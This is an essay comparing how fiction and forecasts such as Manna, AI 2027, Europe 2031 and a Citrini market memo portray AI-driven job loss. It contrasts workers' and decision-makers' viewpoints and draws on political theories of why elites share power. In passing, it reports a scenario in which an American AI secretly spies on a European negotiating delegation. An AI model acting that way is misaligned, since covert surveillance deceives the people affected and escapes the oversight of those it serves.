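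The difference in pay comes from assumptions about the labour market as well as from point of view. In *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI needs human workers while robots are still scarce. Step-by-step instructions help a former office worker because they let her do a factory job without training when employers badly need people. In *Manna* there are more workers than jobs, so the same kind of instructions hurt a worker by making her easy to replace. Both accounts could be true of one person at different times, since the well-paid assembler will be in Jane's position once the factories have made enough robots.

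Good pay doesn't determine what happens when a worker wants to stop. Gideon Lichfield's *Override* describes a warehouse worker, Joe, whose smart glasses lay a green rectangle over what he sees. When he has a muscle spasm, he has to ask the software to tell someone called Stefan that he needs an override, then wait while the message goes off with a soft ping. The cameras in the *AI 2027* factories would presumably record a pause like this. In a story told from the viewpoint of labs and governments, it would be a small loss of output, and readers would have no reason to wonder about Joe's back.

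Workers in these stories don't always dislike being directed by machines. In *The Warehouse* (Hart, 2019), a new worker called Zinnia wears a watch that buzzes on one side or another to show her which way to turn, and soon she can cross the building without looking down. "Pretty cool, huh?" says the colleague helping her settle in. When they shake hands, his skin is cracked and callused. A forecaster could have predicted that the watch would work, but Hart also conveys the pleasure of using it and hints at what the job does to people's hands.

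In the table, the narrator of *Manna* seems to know more than the narrator of a household story normally does. At fifteen, he knows his next instruction and how many minutes of his break are left, but he wouldn't know what the company saved or why it commissioned the software. He adds those facts decades later, much as the adult Pip's knowledge colours the child's view in *Great Expectations*.

### Losses that do not appear on a payslip

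In Anna Ziegelhof's 2025 short story *Lay-offs*, workers at a technology company lose an implant along with their jobs. The device, called a Focus Mate, sits at the back of the neck. It labels people and objects, gives directions, suggests what to say and relays constant chatter from colleagues. It also gives the wearer a mild electric shock for thoughts that don't fit the company's culture. Lara, a project coordinator, arrives for an ordinary day's work after four years on a permanent contract and is laid off. A machine in a booth pulls out her implant and wishes her well for the future.

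She loses her income, health insurance, gym membership, free food and mental health subscriptions at once, and finds that she can hardly drive, choose groceries or concentrate. She has a degree in English literature and could follow the programmers only because the implant translated for her. Part of her competence came from the company, and she lost it with the job. Most accounts of displacement count jobs and pay, so they would miss this loss. Someone who has done her job with an AI's help for years may lose that help when she leaves, because the employer keeps it.

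Lara's first useful act is to look after her young colleague Ali, who has fought the machine and is bleeding from the hand. Lara wraps the hand in a T-shirt left over from the company picnic, drives her home, finds bandages and later makes spaghetti. When they contact a third colleague, Max, he comes for the free food. After the company has got rid of them, the three start to behave like the family it had told its staff they were. Nobody pays Lara for this care, and no employment figure would include it.

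*Lay-offs* also handles status well. Max's friend Elias can't get a job because he has never been able to wear an implant. Lara pities him and speaks to him very slowly, although he drives well, knows the birds by their songs and gets the stolen implant working. Ziegelhof narrates only what Lara knows, so readers see before she does that Elias is managing better than any of them. Lara still ranks people the way her employer did, even though she is now at the bottom of that ranking herself.

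In *Manna*, the narrator loses his home on the same afternoon as his job, because he is in debt, leases nearly everything he has and can't pay the next month's rent. Brain also makes him remember how easy it was, when he was better off, to ignore people in his current position. His roommate keeps reminding him that his family once had a house with a pool, and asks what they did for the billions of people who lived on a dollar or two a day. The narrator admits that he did nothing.

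Omar El Akkad's *Busy* is about shame. In the story, an oil crash, not AI, has wiped out a third of blue-collar jobs. The government has opened "entropy mills", where three and a half million people a day produce random numbers for the minimum wage. They let a machine read their fingerprints, swallow a capsule that counts the bacteria in their gut, or listen to Mozart with electrodes on their heads. A gram of caesium would produce random numbers better, but it wouldn't support three and a half million families. By law, companies that need random numbers must buy them from the mills.

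The narrator's father worked in a mill for 31 years and produced about 96 trillion numbers. One university server in the story uses two or three billion digits an hour, so it would use up his life's work in roughly four to five and a half years. The father knew the work was pointless, but sitting with wires on his head could at least pass for a job. The mill once tried a station where two workers only had to talk to each other while a microphone picked up their conversation. Many of the men became self-conscious, and some of the arguments turned violent. "You can't do that to a man," the father said. "Rub his face in it like that."

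The narrator wonders how many of the men in the queue are mean, recognises the look of someone about to throw a punch, and asks a guard whether she had a good childhood. El Akkad never describes the father hitting his child, but the harm has reached someone who never worked in the mill. *Busy* imagines what one of the "makeshift government jobs" in *AI 2027* might do to a family over three decades. That doesn't mean all such jobs would be like this, and in the last scene an older woman lies back with her headphones on, smiling at the music.

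### Small refusals

People in these stories resist in ways that do their employers little harm, and they rarely strike or march. At Burger-G, workers who know they are about to be late again call the software and quit before it can fire them. This spares them the walk to the car between two guards, and the company benefits too because punctuality improves.

In a story in Lightspeed, a science fiction magazine, a fast-food worker called Yvette swears at the scale that weighs her portions. Swearing changes nothing, but it is one of the few things she chooses to do in the scene. She throws two long fries in the rubbish to correct an error. She can't eat them because a camera is following her and eating waste food means instant dismissal. In Yvette's first week, a pregnant colleague lost her job over the end slice of a tomato.

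Ali refuses more seriously when she closes her fist around her implant to keep it from the machine. But the three colleagues want to repair the device only so that they can find new jobs. They can't make a second one, and Lara expects violence if they have to decide who gets it. At the end, Elias puts it on a rock at the top of a hill and says it's up to them. They might give up the implant altogether, though Ziegelhof doesn't say how they would then pay the rent.

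Only *Busy* has a character with real leverage, a narrator who has become a maintenance technician with a password. On a first service call, the narrator changes the code so that within a day the machine will produce nothing but zeros, and every bank, casino and laboratory that depends on it will stop. The men in the queue have almost no leverage. One of them has waited eight hours for a day's work, and he runs away when a guard tries to photograph him for the blacklist.

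The sabotage comes with no demands that an official could meet to end it. It also threatens the wages of everyone in the queue, since the mills exist to sell numbers. El Akkad ends the story before the next morning, when thousands of people would presumably turn up and find out whether there was still work.

### What the characters cannot find out

In *Lay-offs*, Lara never learns why she lost her job. On a networking site, she sees that contact after contact has posted the same sentence about being "available for a new opportunity". The cause could be a slump, a merger or an AI that does their work, and readers can't tell which. This is realistic, because companies often give staff no useful explanation. But it means the story can't help anyone who wants to prevent the next round of redundancies, since the remedy for a slump would do little about automation.

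The decision-makers also look more united from the workers' point of view. In *Manna*, "the rich" control the elections, the army and the robots, and the story never shows them disagreeing with each other. The only one readers get to know by name is Burger-G's founder, about whom they learn little beyond a salary. A worker who had read only *Manna* wouldn't think to look for the few decision-makers who might change their votes, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* would.

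Nor do the stories give a reliable idea of scale. *Manna* looks as if it does, because Brain supplies so many figures. The narrator says that tens of millions of people have lost minimum-wage jobs. He also says that fewer than 1,500 housing blocks could hold every welfare recipient, at 153,600 people to a block:

1,500 × 153,600 ≈ 230 million people

That is an upper limit, but it would be well over half of all Americans. A policy for thirty million unemployed people would differ greatly from one for two hundred million, but the novella would read much the same in either case.

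Readers can agree about how life in a story feels but disagree about the economy behind it. Rohit Krishnan's "Vignettes from the Takeoff" is a memoir from the future whose narrator still works through AI agents and finds monitoring them exhausting. In the comments on Krishnan's blog, Strange Loop Canon, one reader called it one of the best extrapolations of life after AI. Another thought its economic assumptions were "wishful thinking", because almost no one would be able to live on wages any more and demand would collapse. The story can't settle this dispute, because a writer could choose a narrator who still works even if 99% of people were out of work.

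A third reader picked out the line "every job is the last job". The reader wrote that people used to train their successors, but once a machine has learned the work, nobody needs to teach it again. The current worker still has an income, but the person who would have been hired next loses out. Most household stories miss this kind of displacement because they depend on a character losing something, and a job that nobody offered is hard to show in a scene.

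### Stories by Amazon workers

In the Worker as Futurist project, a group of Canadian academics and a curator paid Amazon workers to write science fiction, whereas the stories discussed so far are by individual authors who chose their own subject. *Writing Back Against Amazon's Empire* (Haiven, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group ran the project. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, is a lifelong fan of science fiction and has used its language to attract investors and inspire staff. The organisers wanted to hear about the future from people who carry out plans like his but have no say in them.

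The project began in the autumn of 2021 with a film club, in which about 25 current and former Amazon workers met online for five weeks to discuss *Squid Game*, *Snowpiercer*, *Star Trek* and other stories about class and work. In one exercise they redesigned the train in *Snowpiercer*, where the rich eat sushi at the front and the poor eat sludge at the back. Haiven, Webb and Benivolski describe the club as a way for the workers to explore their own perspectives on a future from which Amazon had excluded them.

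The writing project started in early 2023 and lasted eight months. The organisers recruited online and chose 13 of the applicants. All worked or had worked for Amazon, or depended on it for most of their wages, and none were managers. They attended workshops on plot, character and world-building, and heard from guest speakers, mostly academics and labour organisers who studied the company. They then had 12 weeks to write a story of 1,500 to 2,500 words about "the world after Amazon", with comments from editors on two drafts. The organisers paid them for attending and for handing in their work, and nine of the 13 finished.

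RiVAL's *The World After Amazon* collects the stories, which are free to read and available as a podcast. Some are about service work, including one about a maid in a gated community who is lonely and afraid until she joins forces with other workers. Another story imagines Amazon taking over private prisons, and another considers solidarity and even love between people and robots. Haiven and colleagues noticed that characters usually gain dignity from other workers or from powerless people, rather than from anyone in authority.

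Other contributors set their stories much further from the warehouse. In *New Entry*, Worker 4 (2024) writes about a distant future in which people have infinite energy but haven't escaped propaganda. Worker 2's "The Museum of Prime" takes place after the fall of Amazon, on an island dominated by a violent local ruler. This Amazon worker could choose any focal character and made the ruler's son the hero. Workers don't necessarily want to write about workers, and the readers most interested in the shop floor may be people who have never worked a ten-hour shift there.

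The collection is weak evidence of what Amazon's workforce thinks. The company officially employs about 1.5 million people, and thirteen couldn't represent them even if chosen at random. The organisers picked applicants who already liked science fiction and had time for eight months of meetings. The title they set assumed that Amazon would come to an end, and many of the speakers were critics of the company, so someone who thought Amazon was a decent employer would have found the assignment odd. The stories show what some workers can imagine when they are supported and paid, which is what the project set out to learn.

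The organisers were aware of part of the problem. Haiven and colleagues warn against romanticising workers' knowledge. They also report that workers found meaning and dignity in Amazon's talk of building the future, even while they doubted and resented it, which doesn't suit a simple story of oppression. But in a passage that Slashdot quotes, the project describes the ordinary worker as someone who "may have encrypted within them the key to destroying" the boss's world, which is a lot to expect a 2,500-word story to reveal. Terence Eden (2025), in *Book Review*, liked the idea of the collection but found the framing a little patronising and the stories uneven. He enjoyed one in which the University of the Phoenix uses AI to write curses on corporations, and thought others were fairly standard tales of exploitation.

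### Invented experience

If forecasters ignore workers' lives, the novelists who describe them may be making them up. Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, had long campaigned for a basic income, as Widerquist points out. His argument in *Manna* works only if the housing blocks are terrible. The research institute Data & Society commissioned *Override* from Lichfield, a journalist, as one of four stories about machine intelligence. Both writers had reasons to write about miserable jobs, and readers who have never worked in a warehouse can't easily tell what the writers observed from what they invented.

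Some authors know the work they write about. Asked about fast food in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Meg Elison said she started at a pizza place at fourteen, where she got her first serious burns and the owners stole her wages. On her worst day in a later job, a vat of cornbread batter tipped over on her. Ziegelhof trained as a computational linguist and lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, so she has probably met people like Lara. Such experience makes the details more trustworthy, but an author can't learn from it how many people will lose their jobs or whether employers will share their records.

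The fictional workplace in *Manna* matches reports from real ones quite well. In 2003 Brain imagined software that set the pace of work and staggered shifts and breaks so that colleagues never met. Two decades later, Haiven and colleagues wrote that algorithms and robots set the pace in Amazon's warehouses, and that the company calculated schedules partly to stop workers from mixing and organising. They are openly hostile to Amazon, so their account isn't neutral confirmation. They also say, though it weakens their argument, that Amazon's warehouse workers often earn more than those at competing firms, whereas everyone who wears a headset in *Manna* earns the minimum wage.

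## Stories told by officials, founders, investors and managers

The decision-makers in *AI 2027* never meet a displaced worker, and Jane at Burger-G doesn't meet the people who chose the software. Civil servants, company founders, investors and middle managers may deal with both decision-makers and workers in their jobs, so they might know why an employer cut its staff and also what happened to the staff afterwards. Three texts from 2026 are told from the point of view of such people.

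### A civil servant and a founder in *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, describes how the European Union loses control of its future. The 18,000-word scenario came out on 11 June 2026 (Science Business, *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). Juijn and colleagues say that everything up to that month really happened, apart from the private lives of two characters. In the speculative part, European governments back a home-grown AI company that can't catch up with its American rivals. The United States rations foreign access to its best AI in 2029. Two years later it demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print advanced chips.

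Caroline Dubois, who is French and 28 when the story opens, works on digital technology in the European Commission's trade department. Christian Vogt, a German, runs a start-up in San Francisco that builds image and video models. They met on a study programme at Berkeley and text each other throughout the story.

*Europe 2031* (2026) takes its format from *AI 2027*, which names none of its invented characters, but adds two named ones. It explains that it added them because you can read about AI's effects in the abstract without being able to "feel it in your bones". It also promises not to use fiction to hide from criticism.

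Christian, a founder, mainly serves the plot by supplying accurate news. In November 2025 he tells Caroline that Claude, Anthropic's AI, now writes most of his company's code and that his engineers manage it like a junior team. When she asks whether that is good for the engineers, he replies, "for now yes". Readers never learn what happened to them, though by 2034 Christian has sold the company and is immensely rich. His character could have shown how a founder decides which employees to keep.

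### Why nobody acts on Caroline's warnings

Caroline comes back from San Francisco in January 2025 and doesn't tell her director what she heard there, because it would sound insane in a Commission meeting. In November she tells her unit that AI companies are using their own models to build the next ones. Someone asks for peer-reviewed studies of the productivity gains. Someone else points out that AI agents for consumers have been disappointing all year, and the meeting moves on. Her colleagues can't easily check for themselves, since Commission policy effectively bans them from using Claude or ChatGPT on work devices.

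The request for studies is reasonable, because Caroline's main source is a friend with money at stake, and officials shouldn't base policy on his text messages. But Christian says a new model now comes out every three months, and a peer-reviewed study usually takes longer than that. The Commission's standard of proof may work well for tariffs, but here it would produce good evidence about models that companies had already replaced.

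Caroline has more success in April 2026. Anthropic holds back a model called Mythos because it is so good at finding security flaws, and gives early access to a group of partners that includes no European company. Caroline works through the night on a memo, and her director listens. European governments, which already know what a threat to national security looks like, soon press Anthropic for access. In September she writes another memo, asking what Europe will do if its own AI company can't catch up, a danger that is years away. The director calls the memo a thoughtful contribution and promises to pass it up the chain, but nothing comes of it.

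The top leaders understand the danger. Their technical advisers want to remove the rules that slow down data centres, while their political advisers warn that voters dislike AI and might vote their governments out. The French president and the German chancellor choose popular measures and tell each other they did what was possible.

In its authors' summary, *Europe 2031* blames incentives and institutions, not individuals. Caroline says much the same in the epilogue, set in 2034, until the AI interviewing her suggests that she doesn't believe it. She then accuses Europe's leaders of lacking courage. Co-author Judith Dada describes her as "ashamed and angry" in a post also called *Europe 2031*. But Caroline has just admitted that leaders who acted might have lost office to populists, who would have undone their work. The epilogue doesn't settle whether more courage would have been enough.

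Some people who work on European AI policy disputed the scenario's portrait of the Commission. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, quotes Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe, who called it unfair and said that Commission staff understand the technology well even if they aren't engineers. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface agreed with part of the scenario's criticism, because European debate had been too quick to dismiss competition at the AI frontier. The plot also gives Caroline an easier job than a real director, who hears many confident warnings, some of them false. The scenario was written in 2026, when the outcome of 2025 was already known, and it invents the later years in which her sceptical colleagues are wrong again.

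### Caroline's brother

In January 2028 few Europeans have lost their jobs to AI. By August a small but growing number of employees are doing "pretend-work", which means they log in, attend meetings and leave most of the rest to AI agents. Employment law makes it hard to dismiss them. An old classmate of Caroline's works three hours a day and has taken up gardening. By February 2030 their employers are losing business to American firms with fewer staff and better AI. Companies still dismiss few people because of AI, but they create hardly any new jobs.

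In a story by Juijn and colleagues, Caroline's younger brother finished a master's degree in logistics the previous summer and has been looking for work ever since. He has been displaced from a job he was never offered, which is hard to show in most household stories. He and Caroline have dinner in Paris once a month, and she pays. He asks her whether he should retrain. There is a shortage of nurses, but he doesn't like the sight of blood. She doesn't know what to tell him.

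In a story set in August 2030, Caroline uses her phone over lunch to watch the French finance minister present a budget. Welfare spending is close to its COVID level, corporate tax revenue has fallen 9%, and a tenth of the budget goes on servicing debt. She thinks of her brother, who has moved back in with their parents. The scene connects the support he may need with the taxes that used to pay for it. It would have been difficult to show why the money was running out if the story had been set entirely in the parents' home.

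Caroline learns about populism mostly from the news. A German party with the slogan "Stop the machines, save German jobs" leads the polls in 2028, and two years later the screens in the Commission's headquarters show young people rioting in Paris and Rome. Her brother is about the same age as the rioters and has the same problem, but the authors don't name him, quote him, or tell readers how he votes or what he thinks of the riots.

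### Sovereignty and the idea of a race

According to its website, *Europe 2031* focuses "almost exclusively on European sovereignty" and only touches on other matters, some of them arguably more pressing. This focus is deliberate and rests on the view that Europe can't reduce the risks of AI, or do much else about it, unless it first keeps some leverage of its own. That view gained some support two days after publication, when, Schaefer reports, the US government told Anthropic to keep its latest model from foreigners and from anyone outside the country. In *Europe 2031*, the United States doesn't block European access to frontier models until 2029.

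The most searching criticism comes from a commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Europe 2031: a response and call for open-ended inquiry*, who argues that the idea of a race determines the plot. A race ranks everyone on a single scale, so Europe's large market, skilled people and factories matter only if they raise its rank. Both rivals need ASML, yet at the end of the story the company is something for Washington to seize rather than Europe's strongest source of leverage.

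The scenario gives a political reason for this. In 2029 European governments consider restricting ASML's exports to American chip factories but fall short of the required majority, partly because Poland and the Baltic states fear Russia and don't want to offend Washington. But the authors also chose the outcome of that vote, and a different one would have changed the ending.

Another commenter defended the scenario as a fire alarm, which shouldn't be judged as a fire-safety report. The post's author agreed that stories can move people to act, but replied that many readers would focus on the story and not on the analysis published alongside it. The author also warned that the scenario's main remedy, building enormous data centres with American partners, might speed up AI development and give American companies more power. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, told Schaefer that only a limited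 number of European firms can build at that scale. In the worst case, he said, Europe could cut the power to American data centres, but only if they were in Europe.

The commenter who objected to the race also complained that the authors hardly engage with trade unions, whose support might decide whether such reforms pass. The story presents workers' leverage as a drawback, because works councils slow down the use of AI and employment protection ties up money that firms could invest. A household story might well describe the same rules as the reason a family kept its income for two more years. The authors' answer is the Danish model, in which companies can dismiss people more freely and the state pays for retraining and income support. They argue that protected jobs will otherwise disappear when foreign competitors win the business. That may be true, but the only evidence in the plot is an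 imagined future.

### An investor's account of mass layoffs

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a fictional market memo dated 30 June 2028. Citrini, a small investment research firm, published it in February 2026 under the heading "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" and called it a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg suggested in *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that the memo had helped push down share prices the week it came out. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak, a fall Citrini explains step by step.

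1. In 2026, AI coding tools let companies build a rough version of software they used to rent. One buyer uses this threat to get 30% off a renewal. Software suppliers earn less and cut staff, and one of them, ServiceNow, cuts 15%.
2. Other employers replace office workers too. A company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.
3. Many displaced professionals take service or gig work, which pushes down pay there. They spend less, and so do people who fear that they'll be next. The country is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and new claims for unemployment benefit later jump to 487,000.
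4. Software companies with large debts start to default. Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar.
5. Life insurers turn out to hold a lot of this debt. Regulators tighten the rules, and markets crash in November 2027.
6. By June 2028 house prices have fallen 11% in a year in San Francisco and 9% in Seattle. Investors begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, although most borrowers are still paying.

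Citrini describes this as a loop with "no natural brake". The company in the second step spends four times as much on AI, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, so it has a reason to buy more AI when sales weaken.

The step from layoffs to lower spending is the least certain. Citrini estimates that white-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending, meaning spending on things people could do without. It also says that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts such spending by 3% to 4%. If 2% of average white-collar workers stopped this spending completely, the fall would be:

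0.02 × 0.75 = 1.5%

The rest of the drop in spending may come from laid-off workers who were unusually big spenders and from former colleagues who cut back out of fear. Citrini mentions both but doesn't show how much each contributes. The size of the recession therefore depends heavily on how worried employed people become, which a layoff count can't measure.

### What a mortgage payment hides

A lender's records show whether a payment arrived. Citrini notes that some households keep up their payments only by draining their savings and putting off repairs, so the trouble takes months to appear in the data. The claims clerk from the opening example, who put off work on her boiler, could be one of these borrowers, and her bank would still list her as up to date.

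Citrini also traces connections that few households could trace themselves. A retired couple might live on an annuity, a regular income bought from a life insurer, and never learn that the insurer had lent their money to a software company. They could lose part of that income because an office they had never heard of replaced its staff.

Individual people hardly appear in the memo. The main exception is a friend of the authors, a product manager at Salesforce who earned $180,000 a year. She loses her job, searches for six months and then drives for Uber for $45,000. Citrini writes that her story matters less than "the second-order math", meaning the effect on pay when a few hundred thousand people do the same. Citrini doesn't say what she gave up or how she replaced the health insurance that came with her job. The drivers who were already struggling get half a sentence. Tenants are missing,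 probably because their missed payments don't threaten the mortgage market. Protesters block the doors of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks, and Citrini notes how much press coverage they get but doesn't mention what they want.

The main economic rebuttal came two days later from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight (2026), in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, pointed out that unemployment was 4.28% and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Flight added that economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead, so nobody should infer the next two years from a hypothetical story. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, presented the reply as saying that the essay showed ignorance of basic macroeconomics.

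Figures from February 2026 can't refute a story in which the damage becomes obvious in 2027, and Citrini wrote that the loop had not yet begun. Flight's argument about speed is stronger. According to AllMind AI's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*, Flight expects the use of AI to follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, because computing power and energy cost money. That would supply the brake that Citrini says is missing. If every company wants more AI at once, its price may rise until some employees are cheaper again. Although Citrini stresses that machines buy nothing, their owners still spend money, and some of what companies save on wages pays for data centres and the people who build them. It would take an economic model to tell whether that makes up for the lost spending, and the memo doesn't include one.

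### How a job disappears without a dismissal

Nobody in Citrini's memo sets out to cause a recession. *The Big Drift* (Lazarus, 2026), an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, describes a similar process inside a single organisation. Lazarus presents the essay as a parable, not a forecast with a timetable.

Once an AI system has proved reliable, managers "stop asking whether to use it" and assume it will always be available. Junior employees used to learn the job by doing routine work. Now the AI does that work, so when a junior employee leaves, the company often doesn't fill the post.

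Suppose a team of twelve loses two people every year and replaces one. After six years it has six members. The company has dismissed nobody, and perhaps no meeting discussed halving the team. Each year a manager made the small, sensible decision to leave one vacancy unfilled. The six people who would have had those jobs work elsewhere or are out of work, and they have no employer to complain to.

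Lazarus shows the result in three short sketches. A graduate in 2027 sends out hundreds of applications, gets no offers and moves back in with her parents, while her older brother settles into a career now closed to newcomers. A manager in his mid-forties, with nearly twenty years at his company and a team of twelve, learns in a brief meeting that a handful of people with AI tools will replace his team and that the company no longer needs him. A woman in her thirties lives on a basic income and lets her AI assistant fill her days.

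The idea of drift explains the graduate's position better than the manager's. Somebody called that Tuesday meeting and somebody decided to shrink the team, but Lazarus doesn't say who, which makes a decision look like something that merely happened. Lazarus also argues that competition makes such changes hard to reverse, but the essay's own example doesn't clearly support this. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI did the work of about 700 customer service agents, but its managers kept questioning the change, and by mid-2025 the company was hiring people again to improve quality.

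The evidence for the last sketch is even weaker. Lazarus cites basic income trials in Finland and in Boulder, Colorado, where payments had no significant effect on employment. But people in the Finnish trial reported better well-being, and the payments in Boulder reduced distress. Neither result suggests that the recipients were aimless, though a trial lasting a year or two can't show how decades without work would affect people.

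### Who could explain the clerk's shorter week?

In the opening example, a board votes in April to release an AI agent, and by September a claims clerk's employer has cut her to 24 hours a week. Citrini's analyst, Lazarus's manager and Caroline could each explain a different part of these events.

Caroline would know most about the politics. In 2031 she follows the talks in Washington on a closed video feed, and one of the six European leaders asks her in a corridor what worries her most. But only the narrator reveals that an American AI has been spying on the European delegation, and she still doesn't know it. She sees the consequences of AI policy at dinner with her brother, but she can't trace his unemployment to any one decision. Without him, she would know about unemployment mainly from statistics and news.

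The analyst might be the first to connect the insurer's higher profits with falling boiler sales. Tracing the money from the company to households could warn a government earlier than an account from either one. But the clerk would appear only as part of a total, and the analyst's readers would want to know what to sell.

The manager may never hear about the AI company's vote, but he knows the rest. He would have been instructed not to replace the two people who left, and would have had to tell the clerk about her hours. He could say who argued for the cut, what it saved and how she reacted. Of the three, he is best placed to connect the two levels, but Lazarus gives him one paragraph, most of it about losing his own job. Readers don't learn what he told his team, or how many vacancies he himself had left unfilled before that Tuesday.

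## When does the experience of workers change what leaders do?

A story about a board's decision to release an AI agent can leave out the company's claims clerks without misleading anyone if nothing they could have done would have changed the vote. But if the directors voted for release because they knew the clerks had no union, the clerks' weakness helped cause the decision, and a story that omits them misstates why the board acted. Which case applies depends on whether workers and voters would have had time to respond, and on what they could have withheld.

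### Decisions made before anyone can respond

The best reason to tell the story from inside an AI company is that the company might make its most important decisions in secret and within weeks, before clerks or Congress could respond. Clerks need months to form a union, and Congress often needs years to pass a law.

By February 2027 in *AI 2027*, the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". Each of these obstacles would need a different remedy. A law forcing companies to disclose their best systems would keep Congress informed, but a divided Congress might not act on the information.

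Some evidence suggests that workers' experience has little effect on what leaders do. Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats were likely to oppose a federal AI bill, partly because they didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes military AI as a "double black box", because nobody can interpret the systems and few people are allowed to inspect the programmes that use them. Some cyber operations finish in milliseconds, too fast for meaningful oversight.

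Scott Alexander argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if events move as fast as they do in the scenario, there won't be time for a grassroots campaign or even for safety legislation. The outcome will then depend on people inside the companies, including the leadership, the alignment team and the ordinary employees, who might "grumble/revolt" if their company behaved irresponsibly. This view gives some workers influence, but only those at the AI companies. Alexander also suggests that companies could publish their safety cases, the arguments and evidence that a system is safe, which would raise the number of people checking their plans from tens to hundreds.

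The footnote also gives a reason to doubt that outsiders are powerless. Kokotajlo and colleagues include overriding state legislation among the favours that OpenBrain hopes to get from the White House. A company would hardly need that favour if state laws couldn't hurt it. Axios found that state lawmakers of both parties had no plans to stop passing AI laws, despite an executive order from President Trump. Even if Congress is slow, outsiders may have influence through state legislatures that can act first.

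The need for speed can also be a convenient argument for people who already hold power. In the slowdown ending, the opposition candidate demands in September 2028 that Congress control the AIs, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. This is the same reasoning as in the footnote, but here a politician uses it to keep an unelected committee in charge. By then the United States and China have signed a treaty and slowed their arms build-up, so there is less need for haste than a year earlier.

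### Why leaders give things away

Leaders who have to worry about everyone else may make concessions. In the nineteenth century, most Western countries gave the vote to people who then used it to obtain large redistribution programmes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites shared the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson developed this account into a general model in *A Theory of Political Transitions*.

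1. A rich elite holds political power. The poor have no vote, but they can threaten revolution.
2. The threat is strongest in a crisis, such as a slump, and fades afterwards.
3. The elite could offer money to end the crisis, but the poor have reason to doubt that the payments will continue once the danger has passed.
4. The elite therefore gives up something that is harder to take back. Once the poor can vote, they help to set taxes in every later year, including the quiet ones.

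The third step is known as a commitment problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded its 2024 economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and their colleague Simon Johnson. In its account of the award, the Academy (2024) used the same problem to explain why inefficient institutions often survive.

The model implies that workers who expect to be automated can't rely on promises they win by striking. Strikes in 2027 might frighten a government into promising $1,000 a month for life to anyone who loses a job to AI. If robots did the strikers' work by 2032, the government could cut the payments without risking another strike. Workers who saw this coming would ask in 2027 for something that doesn't depend on their ability to strike, such as seats on the body that controls the AI. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, both parties promise a basic income, but neither offers ordinary people a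 seat on the Oversight Committee, so whether the income continued would depend on the next election.

Acemoglu and Robinson's history is open to dispute. Governments may also have extended the vote because they needed soldiers or because parties were competing for new supporters. In each case, workers still had something leaders wanted, whether that was votes, military service or the absence of riots.

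In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Their selectorate theory holds that leaders concentrate more on effective public policy when this coalition is larger.

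This is mostly because a ruler who needs more supporters can give each of them less. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on staying in office could give 1,000 essential supporters $1 million each. Ten million essential supporters would get only $100 each, and most of them would probably prefer that the money be spent on a good hospital. Essential supporters also have more reason to stay loyal when the selectorate is large. If 1,000 of them come from a selectorate of a million, the ruler can easily replace any of them.

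Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that leaders who depend on many people also find it harder to keep their jobs. Leaders would therefore usually prefer to depend on fewer people, and AI might make that possible. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and tax officials. If machines did that work, the number of essential supporters could fall sharply without anyone losing the right to vote.

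Kokotajlo and colleagues use a similar idea when they discuss how the Oversight Committee might eventually give up its power. If a member blew the whistle, control could pass to Congress, and a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. Their argument relies on the conscience of a few members of that larger group. In selectorate theory, even members of Congress with no conscience would treat the public better than a committee of ten would, as long as they had to win elections.

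The theory is harder to apply where formal rules don't settle who governs, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the theory's two main concepts are useful in authoritarian states of this kind. An AI company in a crisis might pose the same difficulty. On paper, its board can dismiss the chief executive, but the people the chief executive can't do without may be a dozen engineers or an official in Washington.

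### What happens when leaders no longer need people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) gives two reasons governments and companies look after ordinary people. Their work produces tax revenue and profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and might weaken the second.

Drago and Laine compare this future with states that live on oil. A government with enough oil money has little reason to pay for schools, because it doesn't need educated taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues also liken the country in 2029 to a poor one with giant oil fields, since almost all public revenue will soon come from AI.

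Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Resource income alone can't explain this difference, since it was about the same in both countries. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

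Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an AI-powered autocracy. Its rulers could return to repression after the danger had passed, which is the commitment problem again. They might also use AI surveillance and armed drones to stop a revolt before it started.

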